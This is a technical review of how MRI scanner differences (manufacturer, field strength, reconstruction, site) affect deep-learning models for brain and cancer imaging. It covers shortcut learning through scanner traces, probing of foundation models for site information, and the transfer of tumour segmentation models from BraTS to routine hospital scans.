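Simulations can leave out effects that matter on a real scanner. Posselt and colleagues assume that the texture map averages zero within each tissue, which they acknowledge is wrong when the magnetic or radio field is uneven. Many three-dimensional FLAIR sequences vary their radio pulses in ways that the file header does not record, so the equation can't reproduce them. *Learning an MR acquisition-invariant representation using Siamese neural networks* (2018) simulates 1.5T and 3T brains without uneven fields, so its images lack part of the difference between the two field strengths.

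Real scanners also differ in several ways at once, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. If one change halves the contrast between a lesion and its surroundings and another doubles the noise, the contrast-to-noise ratio falls to a quarter. The abrupt drop that Boone and colleagues found suggests that a network could work under either change alone but fail under both.

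Checking the lesion scores would require scanning patients repeatedly with real changes of setting and running the network on each scan. The volunteers in the study by Posselt and colleagues had such scans, but they were healthy, so their images could confirm only the simulated brightness of normal tissue.

### One set of raw data, two reconstructions

Re-reconstruction avoids the problem of missing effects because the manufacturer's own software makes the change. In *Impact of AIR™ Recon DL on magnetic resonance imaging-based quantitative brain structure*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) scanned 74 healthy adults on a 3T GE scanner. They reconstructed each T1-weighted image twice from the same raw data, once conventionally and once with GE's deep-learning method, and measured both versions with CAT12, a brain volumetry program.

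The hippocampus measured about 4% larger on each side with deep learning (3.93 mL compared with 3.78 mL on the left). Cortical thickness differed significantly in 124 of 148 regions. The increase in hippocampal volume is about as large as a year's loss in Alzheimer's disease, so a software upgrade between two visits could hide that loss. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger volumes to clearer edges, but they had no expert outlines to show which volumes were more accurate.

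Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Grey matter rose by 13.8 mL on average and white matter fell by 9.3 mL, yet the reported total fell by 21.4 mL. The hippocampal p-values of around 0.01 are also higher than a steady 4% increase in 74 people would produce. Either the effect varied widely between people, or the analysis did not make full use of the pairing.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based reconstruction for three-dimensional volumetric brain MRI*, tested a Philips method and found no significant differences when they measured six structures with FastSurfer in ten volunteers and 22 patients. One of the team works for Philips. The volunteers had a reference scan of about nine minutes and faster scans with and without deep learning. The paper does not state whether the faster scans with and without deep learning used the same raw data. The table shows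 the volunteers' hippocampal volume in thousandths of intracranial volume.

| Scan | Without deep learning | With deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, 9 min 16 s | 5.880 | – |
| Faster, 4 min 6 s | 6.032 | 5.877 |
| Fastest, 2 min 6 s | 5.903 | 5.867 |

On the four-minute scan, deep learning lowered the result by 2.6%, almost exactly to the reference value. The other five structures also measured smaller relative to intracranial volume, so a change in the intracranial estimate may partly explain the drop. The statistical tests treated the scans as if they came from different people, and hippocampal volume varied by about 15% between volunteers, so the tests could not detect a shift of 2–4%.

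The patients' scans do not isolate the effect of the reconstruction either, because the team compared a four-minute scan without deep learning to a two-minute scan with it. In *Reliability of brain volume measures of accelerated 3D T1-weighted images*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2024) instead simulated faster scans by leaving out 65% or more of the data from existing ones, so the patient could not have moved between versions.

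## Models trained on one manufacturer or field strength and tested on another

Archives of scans include far more patients than simulations or repeat scans do. Researchers who split an archive by scanner usually train one model on each group and test each model on both groups.

With two groups, A and B, there are two ways to calculate what the change of scanner cost a model trained on A:

same-model loss = (trained on A, tested on A) − (trained on A, tested on B)

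same-patient loss = (trained on B, tested on B) − (trained on A, tested on B)

The same-model loss compares scores on different patients, so it also rises if the patients in group B are harder to classify. The same-patient loss avoids this problem, but it compares two models, and one may have been trained on more scans.

### Prostate and breast cancer

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, used this design on seven public datasets (four CT, two MRI and one chest X-ray). They randomly assigned two thirds of each manufacturer's patients to training and a sixth each to validation and testing, and ran every experiment ten times. They rescaled all images by mean and standard deviation, so a simple difference in gain is unlikely to explain the losses in performance.

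The prostate scans came from 1,476 patients at three Dutch centres, and the networks predicted whether a slice contained a tumour. The breast scans came from Duke University, and the networks used a small block of the scan around a known tumour to predict whether the cancer was above stage 2. The table gives the average AUC over the ten runs.

| Task and training scans | Same make | Other make | Change |
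|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 | −0.286 |
| Prostate, other makes | 0.692 | 0.657 | −0.035 |
| Breast, GE | 0.836 | 0.764 | −0.072 |
| Breast, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 | +0.005 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that changing scanners reduces performance most for MRI, by an average of 0.097, compared with 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. They suggest that CT does better because its acquisition is more standardised. But the MRI average depends heavily on the Siemens-trained prostate network. Without that result, the average drop is 0.034, about half the X-ray figure, which comes from a single dataset.

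The loss of 0.286 also overstates the effect of the scanner. Even a network trained on the non-Siemens prostate scans reached only 0.692 on them, either because those patients were harder to classify or because it had too few scans to learn from. The Siemens-trained network scored 0.187 lower than that network on the same patients. The same-patient losses for the other three networks, in table order, are 0.134, 0.027 and 0.040. The average of all four is still 0.097, because it uses the same eight scores, but both prostate losses are now much larger than both breast losses. Without the Siemens-trained prostate network, the average is 0.067, the same as for X-ray.

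An AUC of 0.505 means the network ranked slices no better than chance. The paper's table and appendix are inconsistent on this result. According to the appendix, prostate networks trained on Siemens scans generalised well and those trained on other makes did not. Swapping the labels on the two prostate rows would resolve the inconsistency, but nothing in the paper confirms that they were mislabelled.

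The breast results are more consistent, but they varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.085 to 0.138, so a difference of 0.005 in either direction is meaningless. The breast scans came from two makes of scanner at the same hospital, while the prostate scans came from three centres. Differences between those centres could account for part of the larger drop in performance on prostate scans.

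### Dementia, Parkinson's disease and ALS

Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, trained networks to distinguish patients from healthy controls on T1-weighted brain scans. The scans for Alzheimer's disease came from two phases of ADNI, and the first of these also provided scans for mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that can precede dementia). Scans for Parkinson's disease and ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement) came from two other research collections.

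The team trained each network on scans from GE, Philips or Siemens and tested it on scans from the other two manufacturers. When a person had several scans, the team kept them in the same set. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the three training manufacturers and the four best networks.

| Task | Same make | Other makes | Other makes after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, ADNI phase 1 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
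| Alzheimer's, ADNI phase 2 | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 70.9 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Parkinson's disease | 76.5 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| ALS | 73.8 | 60.6 | 60.1 |

Accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, and by 13 to 14 points for the other two diseases. These losses occurred despite bias field correction, intensity standardisation and resampling to 1 mm voxels.

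The averages hide large differences between manufacturers. In the first phase of ADNI, GE-trained networks lost about 3 points of accuracy on other manufacturers' scans, while Philips-trained networks lost 9. Controls made up 62% of the Philips scans but 50% of the GE and Siemens scans, so the Philips-trained networks may have learned to classify too many scans as healthy. Choosing a new cut-off might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the study did not report AUC, so it isn't clear how much.

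ComBat, the method in the last column, is a statistical correction originally developed for gene measurements. For each measurement, it estimates how far each site's average and spread differ from the overall pattern, after allowing for traits such as age and sex. It then removes the difference:

corrected value = (value − expected value − site shift) / site scale + expected value

Kushol and colleagues applied ComBat to the images, treating each manufacturer as a site and each voxel as a measurement. Accuracy improved in only 13 of 60 combinations of task, training manufacturer and network, and fell by almost 3 points on average. The team points out that earlier successes with ComBat mostly involved a limited set of measurements, such as the volumes of brain regions. Even after alignment, a voxel near the cortex may contain grey matter in one person and fluid in another, so the estimated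 "site" difference there mixes anatomy with scanner effects. The corrected images also lost some fine detail in the cortex. A modified version, ComBat-GAM, blurred the images so badly that the team did not use them for classification.

The networks also learned to identify a person's sex, with accuracies of 84–97% and little difference between makes. But the team reports these results only for networks tested on the make they had trained on. The results show that each make's images contain enough information for this easier task, but not that a network trained on one make could do it on another.

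### Different scanners, different patients

The ALS scans show how much patients scanned on different manufacturers' machines can differ. The figures in the table below come from Kushol and colleagues' published demographic data.

| Make | Scans | Share from patients | Average age, patients | Average age, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 49 | 37% | 54.0 | 60.1 |
| Siemens | 410 | 46% | 60.1 | 54.9 |
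| Philips | 86 | 57% | 62.4 | 61.7 |

In the Siemens group, patients were about five years older than controls, whereas in the GE group they were six years younger. A network trained on the Siemens scans could learn to treat ordinary age-related shrinkage as a sign of ALS. This would cause errors on the GE scans even if the two makes of scanner produced identical images.

The GE group was also very small. Each GE network was trained on about 34 scans (70% of the group) and tested on about seven other GE scans (15%). GE-trained networks dropped 17 points on scans from other makes, while Siemens-trained networks, which had about eight times as many scans, dropped 9.5. Some of the apparent scanner effect may therefore come from too little training data.

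The Parkinson's results have a different problem. The GE group contained 123 patient scans but only 34 control scans, and the Philips group had a similar imbalance, so the team added healthy controls from ADNI to even out the numbers. The added controls averaged about 75 years old, compared with about 60 for the original controls and 62 for the patients. A network could therefore get many answers right by recognising older brains or scans from a different study.

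GE and Philips received most of the added controls. Networks trained and tested on the same make were 83% accurate for GE and 78% for Philips, compared with 69% for Siemens. Kushol and colleagues mention the added controls as a possible reason for the gap. If they are right, the same-make scores for GE and Philips are too high, which exaggerates the drop on other makes. The Siemens-trained networks, which this problem would have affected least, lost about 9 points rather than 14.

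Differences between patients can be large enough to create a loss of this size on their own, and someone who knew only the scanner makes could easily blame the scanner. *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (2026) compares two collections of scans from people with long-standing strokes. A network trained on the first collection had a Dice score of 0.50 on the second, while a network trained on the second scored 0.73 on the first. The collections also differed in lesion size. When the test used only patients from the second collection whose lesion volumes matched those in the first, the scores were 0.63 and 0.66, and the difference was no longer significant. In another test, a network trained on small lesions scored 0.07 on large ones.

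Comparisons by field strength have the same weakness. Most scans in the first phase of ADNI were taken at 1.5T, and those in the next phases at 3T. *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018) reports higher balanced accuracy for the 3T scans in every comparison, by 1 to 3 points for separating Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing and by 6 to 9 points for predicting whether mild cognitive impairment would progress. The paper's explanation is the better signal-to-noise ratio at 3T, but the two groups also joined the study in different years. When Macdonald and colleagues scanned the same people at both field strengths, hippocampal volume separated patients from controls equally well at each.

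### Similar protocols and unfamiliar contrast

Manufacturer and field strength describe an image only roughly, so *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* (Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) compared image collections by how similar their protocols were.

Their network, AVRA, takes an unprocessed T1-weighted scan and grades shrinkage around the hippocampus from 0 to 4, on a scale that doctors use when diagnosing dementia. One neuroradiologist had graded all 3,117 scans, so differences between raters could not affect the results. The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

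κ = 1 − (average disagreement observed) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

The table shows the results for a version of AVRA trained only on ADNI, whose sites all follow closely matched protocols. Disagreement is the number of grades between the two ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance; two radiologists typically reach 0.6–0.8.

| Test scans | Protocol | Kappa |
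|---|---|---|
| ADNI, new patients | Matched across sites | 0.70 |
| AddNeuroMed, a European study | Designed to match ADNI | 0.72 |
| A Swedish memory clinic | Routine, varied | 0.65 |
| Twelve European sites | Routine, varied | 0.61 |
| One of these sites, "C1" | One 3T scanner | 0.34 |
| Another of these sites, "C2" | One 3T scanner | 0.67 |

AVRA performed as well in AddNeuroMed as in ADNI, although the scans came from hospitals in other countries. At C1, its grades were systematically too low, with a root mean squared error of 0.87 of a grade, compared with 0.47 at C2 (both calculated from the reported mean squared errors).

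Field strength can't explain the gap between the two clinics, because each used a single 3T scanner. The radiologist's grades also had a similar distribution at each clinic. The contrast between tissues differed visibly, and at C1 it looked unlike the ADNI images. Contrast is the most likely explanation, although the team did not test whether correcting it would restore AVRA's performance, and the share of women also differed, at 23% in C1 and 41% in C2. A developer who had tested AVRA only at C2 would have concluded that it was ready for other clinics.

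Differences in disease seemed to matter less. AVRA had been trained on people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease, yet at the twelve European sites it agreed better with the radiologist on patients with dementia with Lewy bodies (0.63) or Parkinson's disease dementia (0.69) than on those with Alzheimer's disease (0.51). Mårtensson and colleagues suggest this is because AVRA underestimated high grades most, and patients with Alzheimer's disease had more high grades.

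Other evidence suggests that the scanner's make is a poor guide to how well a model will transfer. *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* describes a model that classifies scans as usable or unusable. When trained on 3T Siemens scans, it had a balanced accuracy of 72.4% on Siemens scans at other field strengths, slightly lower than on GE scans (73.3%) or Philips scans (76.6%). A version trained on Siemens scans at all field strengths scored 84% on Philips scans but 75% on GE scans, so how well a model works on another manufacturer's scans depends on which manufacturer it is.

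Results for field strength are mixed. Mårtensson and colleagues cite an earlier study of ADNI in which a simpler classifier lost the most accuracy when it was trained at one field strength (1.5T or 3T) and tested at the other, but performed well on new scanners at the same field strength. In contrast, *CATNUS* (2025) presents a network for outlining the small nuclei within the thalamus, trained only on 3T scans. Its developers tested it on scans of the same people, who had travelled between six scanners from three manufacturers, some at 1.5T and some at 3T. After intensity standardisation, its results had an overall coefficient of variation of only 1.1%, which is a measure of consistency rather than accuracy.

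The task and the sequence matter too. *Deep learning-based detection and segmentation of diffusion abnormalities in acute ischemic stroke* reports similar Dice scores across manufacturers and field strengths for most of the networks it tested. Two networks scored significantly lower on GE than on Siemens scans, but the test set had few GE scans. Peng (2026) identifies a change of sequence as the main barrier to clinical use of models that outline the pancreas, ahead of differences between centres.

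### Training on many scanners

One remedy is to include many kinds of scan in the training set. A fair test of this keeps the amount of data constant, because a larger training set usually helps whether or not it is more varied. Mårtensson and colleagues therefore replaced ADNI scans one for one with scans from another collection, each time matching the person's grade. Every version of AVRA trained on 1,568 scans with the same mix of grades.

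Replacing some ADNI scans with scans from AddNeuroMed, which had similar protocols, barely changed kappa at C1, from 0.34 to 0.33. Adding routine clinical scans raised it to between 0.38 and 0.58, depending on which scans the team used, even though none came from C1. Agreement on new ADNI patients hardly fell, staying between 0.68 and 0.71. At C2, where AVRA already worked well with a kappa of 0.67, the different training sets gave values from 0.60 to 0.68.

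Some training sets included scans from the same European sites as the test patients. This helped only moderately, raising kappa from 0.62 to at most 0.68 across half of the patients from those sites.

Mårtensson and colleagues also compared two versions of AVRA, one trained on the widest range of scans and one trained only on ADNI, using scans of 12 people who were each scanned twice on three Siemens machines in one day. For many of these people, grades varied slightly more with the version trained on the widest range. But the ADNI version gave consistently lower grades, which the researchers consider a worse fault than the extra variation.

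Kushol and colleagues compared networks trained on scans from one manufacturer with networks trained on a mixture from all three. With about the same number of training scans, the mixed networks were 3 to 5 points less accurate than single-manufacturer networks tested on their own manufacturer's scans, but 1 to 11 points more accurate than those tested on other manufacturers' scans. For the ALS scans, the team could reduce only the Siemens group, because the other two were already small.

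This comparison is inexact because the networks trained on mixed data were tested on scans from all three manufacturers, but it suggests that the best training set depends on where a model will be used. A hospital with only GE scanners might do better with a network trained on GE scans, while a company selling to many hospitals would probably do better with one trained on a mixture.

Combining scans from several manufacturers usually also means having more scans. When Kushol and colleagues trained on all the scans from all three manufacturers, the training set roughly tripled for most tasks, but accuracy was about the same as for networks trained and tested on a single manufacturer's scans, except for mild cognitive impairment, where it was 3 points higher. The extra variety seems to have offset much of the benefit of the extra data.

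Pooling scans from different scanners doesn't always improve a model, even though it adds training data. In the quality-control study, a classifier trained on scans from all the scanners did better than versions trained on only some of them in two of three comparisons. In the third, a version trained only on 3T scans was 3.4 points more accurate on 1.5T scans than the pooled one. *Native space based pipelines outperform template space based pipeline in subcortical segmentation* (2026) combines 3T and 7T scans to train networks that outline deep brain structures. It concludes that mixing field strengths is at least safe, but that the benefit for 3T scans is uncertain.

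Guo and colleagues tested training sets in which 10% to 50% of the scans came from the other manufacturer. Adding these scans made little difference for CT. For prostate scans, it helped networks trained mainly on non-Siemens images but not those trained mainly on Siemens images, according to the paper's appendix, which disagrees with its table. When the other manufacturer had too few scans to reach the desired share, the team duplicated them, which gave them more weight but added no new patients.

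They also tried adding random noise to the training images as an easy substitute for real variety. This never improved accuracy on the other manufacturer's scans, and it reduced accuracy on the original manufacturer's. The noise may have been too strong. If the team added it after rescaling, even the weakest level had the same standard deviation as the image, and the networks Boone and colleagues tested failed at about a third of that level.

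A varied training set also needs a similar mix of patients and controls from each manufacturer. Otherwise, a network can get answers right by recognising the scanner. The networks in the study by Kushol and colleagues could recognise the scanner with more than 98% accuracy in three of the four datasets.

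## Scanner traces that stand in for the diagnosis

Kushol and colleagues' networks could identify the scanner, but that helps with diagnosis only if patients and controls tend to be scanned on different machines. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model uses the scanner as a cue to the diagnosis, and such a model will do worse wherever scanner and diagnosis are unrelated.

### The 80/20 example

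Suppose an archive holds scans of 100 patients and 100 controls. 80 of the patients and 20 of the controls had a 3T scan, and everyone else had a 1.5T scan. A program that detects only field strength could label every 3T scan "patient" and every 1.5T scan "control". It would correctly label 80 patients and 80 controls, giving an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.80, without detecting any sign of disease.

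Testing the program on a random held-out part of the archive would not expose the problem, because that part would have the same imbalance. At a hospital where half of each group has a 3T scan, accuracy would fall to 50%. If a hospital had only a 3T scanner, the program would label everyone a patient.

A real model would probably use both the scanner and signs of disease. In this archive, a 3T scan multiplies the odds of disease by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a 1.5T scan divides them by 4. If someone's anatomy suggests odds of 3 to 1 against disease, a 3T scan changes them to 4 to 3 in favour.

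The table shows the accuracy of a model that combines the two clues optimally for this archive. These figures hold if the evidence from anatomy is normally distributed with the same spread in patients and controls, and if anatomy is equally visible at both field strengths.

| Accuracy from anatomy alone | With the scanner clue, same archive | Same model, imbalance gone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 50% |
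| 70% | 82% | 59% |
| 80% | 86% | 73% |
| 90% | 93% | 87% |

The scanner clue inflates the score most when the signs of disease are weak. But once the imbalance is gone, a model that could have reached 70% everywhere reaches only 59%, because it still adjusts its answers for the scanner.

### Field strength and diagnosis in ADNI

The best-known case involves the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). *MRI Field Strength Predicts Alzheimer's Disease* (Thibeau-Sutre, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues, 2022) showed that ignoring field strength can bias the measured performance of deep-learning models that predict which people with early symptoms will progress to dementia. It also discussed ways to avoid this bias.

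How much a model could gain from field strength depends on which ADNI scans researchers select. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) used one scan per person and published the share of each group scanned at 1.5T. They counted mild cognitive impairment as progressive if the person was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease within five years.

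| Group | People | Share at 1.5T |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 335 | 52% |
| Healthy controls | 648 | 34% |
| Progressive mild cognitive impairment | 254 | 72% |
| Stable mild cognitive impairment | 260 | 47% |

Here, in contrast to the 80/20 example, patients were more likely than controls to be scanned at the lower field strength. A program that labelled every 1.5T scan "Alzheimer's" would have a balanced accuracy of (52 + 66) / 2 = 59%. The same rule would separate progressive from stable impairment with a balanced accuracy of 63%. *PANDA* (2026) used a different selection of 1,021 people from ADNI, with 40% of patients and 21% of controls at 1.5T, and the rule would again have a balanced accuracy of 59%.

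For predicting progression, 63% is close to the balanced accuracies of 60–71% that real classifiers achieved in *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease*. That study scored the 1.5T and 3T scans separately, and a field-strength detector would do no better than chance within either group, so field strength alone can't explain its results. But when the two groups are pooled, a score of 63% could come entirely from the scanner's field strength.

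Scanner and diagnosis can become linked even when nobody sends patients to a particular machine. ADNI moved from 1.5T to 3T after its first phase, so any change in the mix of patients between phases would be enough to create the link.

Testing on a second group from the same archive may not reveal that a model uses field strength as a sign of disease. Petersen and colleagues trained their models to separate Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing, then also tested them on two groups with mild cognitive impairment. In both comparisons, 1.5T scans are more common in the group with the worse outlook, so a model that had learned to associate 1.5T with disease would score better on both. Their neural network shows no sign of having gained much this way. It did worse than a simple logistic regression based on age and three volumes, even though it received the whole image.

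*PANDA* kept the proportions of diagnosis and field strength the same in the training and test sets. This makes the test set representative of the archive but also preserves the imbalance, so the team planned separate analyses by field strength.

Two other studies of ADNI suggest that scanner differences matter little. *MRI-based Alzheimer's disease prediction via distilling the knowledge in multi-modal data* (2021) statistically corrected the test images for scanner differences and reran the trained networks. AUC for predicting progression changed by at most 0.008 in 12 comparisons. However, each test set came from a single phase of ADNI, where field strength varies much less than in the full collection, so the test provides little evidence on whether the networks use field strength as a shortcut.

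*Impact of image acquisition systems on Alzheimer's disease-related atrophy detection* also found that correcting for the scanner reduced classification errors only slightly or not at all. It found small but significant improvements with one volumetry program when one of the groups had mild cognitive impairment. Brain changes are subtler in that group, so scanner effects are larger by comparison.

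### Recognising the site after careful preprocessing

In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) tested whether preprocessing removes the scanner traces that a model could use as a shortcut. They chose scans that should have been hard to tell apart. They took 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, and matched the two groups for age and sex. Both studies used 3T Siemens scanners with 32-channel head coils and similar MP-RAGE settings, although the scanner models differed.

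The team removed the skull from each image, corrected the bias field, aligned the brains and rescaled brightness by mean and standard deviation. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify which study each scan came from. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When alignment also stretched the brains to a common size, accuracy rose to 99%, possibly because resampling leaves its own traces.

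The scanner also affected maps of grey matter, which should show anatomy alone. The classifier identified which study a map came from with 80% to 97% accuracy, depending on the software and the type of alignment. Age and sex can't explain this, but the volunteers may have differed in other ways.

Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, found a similar effect in FreeSurfer measurements, which retain some scanner information even when the model never receives an image. A classifier given 55 volumes and 70 cortical thicknesses per person picked the right study out of 17 for 71.5% of scans. A classifier given only age and sex reached 37.9%, so part of the result comes from whom each study recruited.

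Images usually reveal the scanner's make and field strength too. Bento, Park and Frayne (2021), in *Machine Learning-based Analysis of Heterogeneous, Multi-center MR Datasets*, trained a small network on three slices from the middle of each brain. The network correctly identified both the manufacturer, out of three, and the field strength, out of two, for 92% of test scans, compared with 17% by chance.

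Glocker and colleagues then tested how such traces affect a classifier. They used sex rather than disease as the label because they could choose how many men and women to take from each study. In one setup, they recreated the 80/20 imbalance with real scans. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in identifying sex.

| Data | Brain size kept | Brain size equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, matched | 82.6% | 79.7% |
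| 80/20 imbalance between studies | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| All women from one study, all men from the other | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Train on Cam-CAN, test on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Train on UK Biobank, test on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

The 80/20 imbalance raised accuracy by 3 points when the images preserved brain size and by 5 when they did not. The calculation behind the worked example predicts slightly larger rises of about 5 and 6 points. Brain size is a strong clue to sex, and removing it made the classifier depend more on which study a scan came from. When the sexes were completely separated between studies, accuracy reached 99%, even though the images then contained less information about sex.

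### Site information in foundation models

Foundation models are large networks trained on many scans and reused for new tasks. Researchers often probe such a model by "freezing" it, which leaves its weights unchanged, and training a simple classifier, called a probe, on its output. Even if the probe predicts something well, the model may not have learned it during training.

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested that conclusion on scans from two collections of people with and without autism, ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II. The comparison used six hospitals or universities from each collection, with none in common. Because guessing is right more often when there are fewer choices, the study rescales balanced accuracy:

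score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

K is the number of possible answers. A score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect performance. With six sites, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 96%.

Rahbar probed one model trained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank and another trained on CT scans. Both predicted site far better than they predicted any personal characteristic. The highest value for age, sex or autism in ABIDE-I was 0.41.

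The study then added two negative controls to show how well the probe works without a trained network. The first used a network of the same design with random weights. The second used no network, but shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and gave the 1,728 brightness values directly to the probe.

| Input to the probe | Site score, ABIDE-I | Site score, ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on brain MRI | 0.95 | 0.87 |
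| Model trained on CT | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Untrained model | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Shrunken image | 0.95 | – |

(The shrunken-image result comes from 331 of the 546 people and a single split of the data.)

The scans therefore already contained site information, and the model did not need training to extract it. Training the model on cleaner data would not remove that information.

Sites differ in the people scanned as well as the scanner. Adjusting the models' output for age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score, but other differences, such as head movement, could still contribute to it. Rahbar also didn't remove the skull, correct the bias field or align the heads, so the position of the head or the amount of neck in view might identify some sites. Ordinary preprocessing would remove many of these clues, but Glocker and colleagues still found strong traces after it.

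A high site score does not show that a diagnosis relies on the site, because the probes for site and diagnosis are separate classifiers with their own weights. If every site has the same proportion of patients, knowing the site does not help predict the diagnosis, and a well-fitted diagnosis probe would give the site little weight.

Rahbar's segmentation experiment shows that a network can work well even when site information is easy to find. A decoder (the part of a network that turns its internal output into an outline) trained on scans from two sites reached a Dice score of 0.84 against SynthSeg's outlines on scans from four other sites.

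Removing site information from a model can do more harm than leaving it in. Rahbar repeatedly trained a classifier to recognise the site and removed the patterns it used. Doing this at all five stages of the network cut the Dice score from 0.84 to 0.18, while removing the same number of random patterns left it at 0.83. The patterns that identified the site evidently also contained anatomical information. Removing them did not significantly improve predictions of sex or autism at new sites, but those predictions were weak to begin with.

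### Testing whether a diagnosis relies on the scanner

**Matched sampling** uses equal numbers of patients and controls from each scanner, so the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis. If a model's score drops on a matched test set, the model may have been using the scanner to predict the diagnosis. In the 80/20 example, matching would keep only 20 patients and 20 controls at each field strength, or 80 of the 200 scans. It would discard a smaller share of the ADNI selection used by Petersen and colleagues. All 335 people with Alzheimer's disease could be paired with a control at the same field strength, leaving 313 controls unused.

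Matching for field strength alone may not be enough. Glocker and colleagues' two groups had the same field strength and manufacturer, and the classifier could still distinguish them. Matching by individual scanner is safer, if each one has scanned both patients and controls. Researchers who train on a matched set also need a random set of the same size for comparison. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of having less data for the effect of removing a shortcut.

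**Leave-one-site-out testing** trains a model on every site except one, tests it on that site, and repeats this for each site. A model that only detects field strength can still score well, depending on how researchers calculate the score. Suppose one held-out site has a 3T scanner and 80% patients, and another has a 1.5T scanner and 20% patients. A model that labels only the 3T scans as patients would be 80% accurate at each site, and its AUC would be 0.80 if researchers pooled the two sites. Balanced accuracy or AUC calculated within each site would correctly show chance performance.

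A poor result at a new site doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. When Glocker and colleagues trained a model to identify sex using one study alone, the scanner could not have helped, because all the training scans came from the same machine. Yet with brain size equalised, unfamiliar images were enough to reduce accuracy on Cam-CAN to 62% after training on UK Biobank, compared with 78% after training on Cam-CAN itself.

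**Scanning the same people on two machines** separates the effects more clearly, because the disease hardly changes between scans. A model that had fully learned the 80/20 shortcut would estimate 16 times higher odds of disease from a person's 3T scan than from their 1.5T scan, for patients and controls alike. A consistent offset in measured volumes between the scanners could also push everyone towards one diagnosis, so the best comparison is with a second model trained on matched data. If only the first model's estimates shift, the imbalance in its training data is the likely cause.

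Abdulkadir, Mortamet and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of hardware heterogeneity on the performance of SVM Alzheimer's disease classifier*, ran a paired test on 96 people from ADNI. Each person was scanned twice at 1.5T and twice at 3T, with about three weeks on average between the two field strengths. The classifier computed a score from grey matter maps, and a positive score meant Alzheimer's disease. The scores of patients and controls differed by 1.02 on average. The score varied with a standard deviation of 0.08 between repeat scans on one machine and 0.20 between field strengths.

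Neither patients nor controls shifted consistently towards one diagnosis, although the team, some of whom worked for Siemens, estimated that changing hardware would alter about 5% of decisions. But the classifier had trained on 316 people scanned only at 1.5T, so it couldn't have learned a link between field strength and disease. The result therefore doesn't rule out that shortcut in models trained on the later, more imbalanced mixture of ADNI scans.

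## Brain tumour segmentation in routine hospital scans

Doctors use outlines of brain tumours to plan treatment and track growth. Many models that draw these outlines are trained on BraTS, the public scans from the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge, which began in 2012. The organisers standardise the scans before releasing them, but a hospital's own scans are not standardised. Moving a model from BraTS to a hospital therefore changes the patients, the image preparation and sometimes the rules for outlining a tumour, as well as the scanners.

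### How routine scans depart from BraTS

The main BraTS collection covers gliomas, tumours that grow from the brain's supporting cells. Each patient has four MRI scans: T1-weighted, T1-weighted after a gadolinium injection, T2-weighted and FLAIR. Gadolinium is a contrast agent that brightens tissue with leaky blood vessels. The organisers convert the files to a research format, remove the skull from the images, align them to a standard brain template and resample them to 1 mm voxels (Amod, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Gap*).

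Experts then mark three parts of each tumour: the enhancing tumour (the part that gadolinium brightens), the dead tissue inside it, and the swelling around it (oedema). Most studies report Dice scores for three nested regions. The smallest is the enhancing tumour, the tumour core adds the dead tissue, and the whole tumour adds the oedema.

According to *Systematic Evaluation of Image Tiling Adverse Effects on Deep Learning Semantic Segmentation*, BraTS scans come from 1T, 1.5T and 3T machines at many institutions, so training on BraTS exposes a model to both common field strengths, 1.5T and 3T. *Data Augmentation for Brain-Tumor Segmentation* reports that one to four experts followed clearly defined rules to outline the tumours in scans from each of the 285 patients in the 2018 edition. By 2021 the training set had grown to 1,251 patients.

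A routine examination can differ from this in several ways:

- Slices are often thick and may have gaps between them. *An optimal brain tumor segmentation algorithm for clinical MRI dataset*, from a hospital in Thiruvananthapuram, India, names both as reasons why results on BraTS may not carry over.
- One of the four sequences may be missing.
- The skull is still in the image and the sequences are not aligned, so the hospital has to do this preparation itself. Software that removes the skull can also cut away tumour close to it.
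- The patient may already have had surgery or radiotherapy.
- The tumour may not be a glioma, and nobody may know its type at the time of the scan.

Resampling thick slices to 1 mm voxels does not restore the missing detail, and artificial sharpening may not help either. *Training Beyond Convergence* (2026) cites an attempt to sharpen scans from African hospitals with a super-resolution network, which did not improve segmentation. The researchers who tried this attributed the result to the scanner never having captured the missing information.

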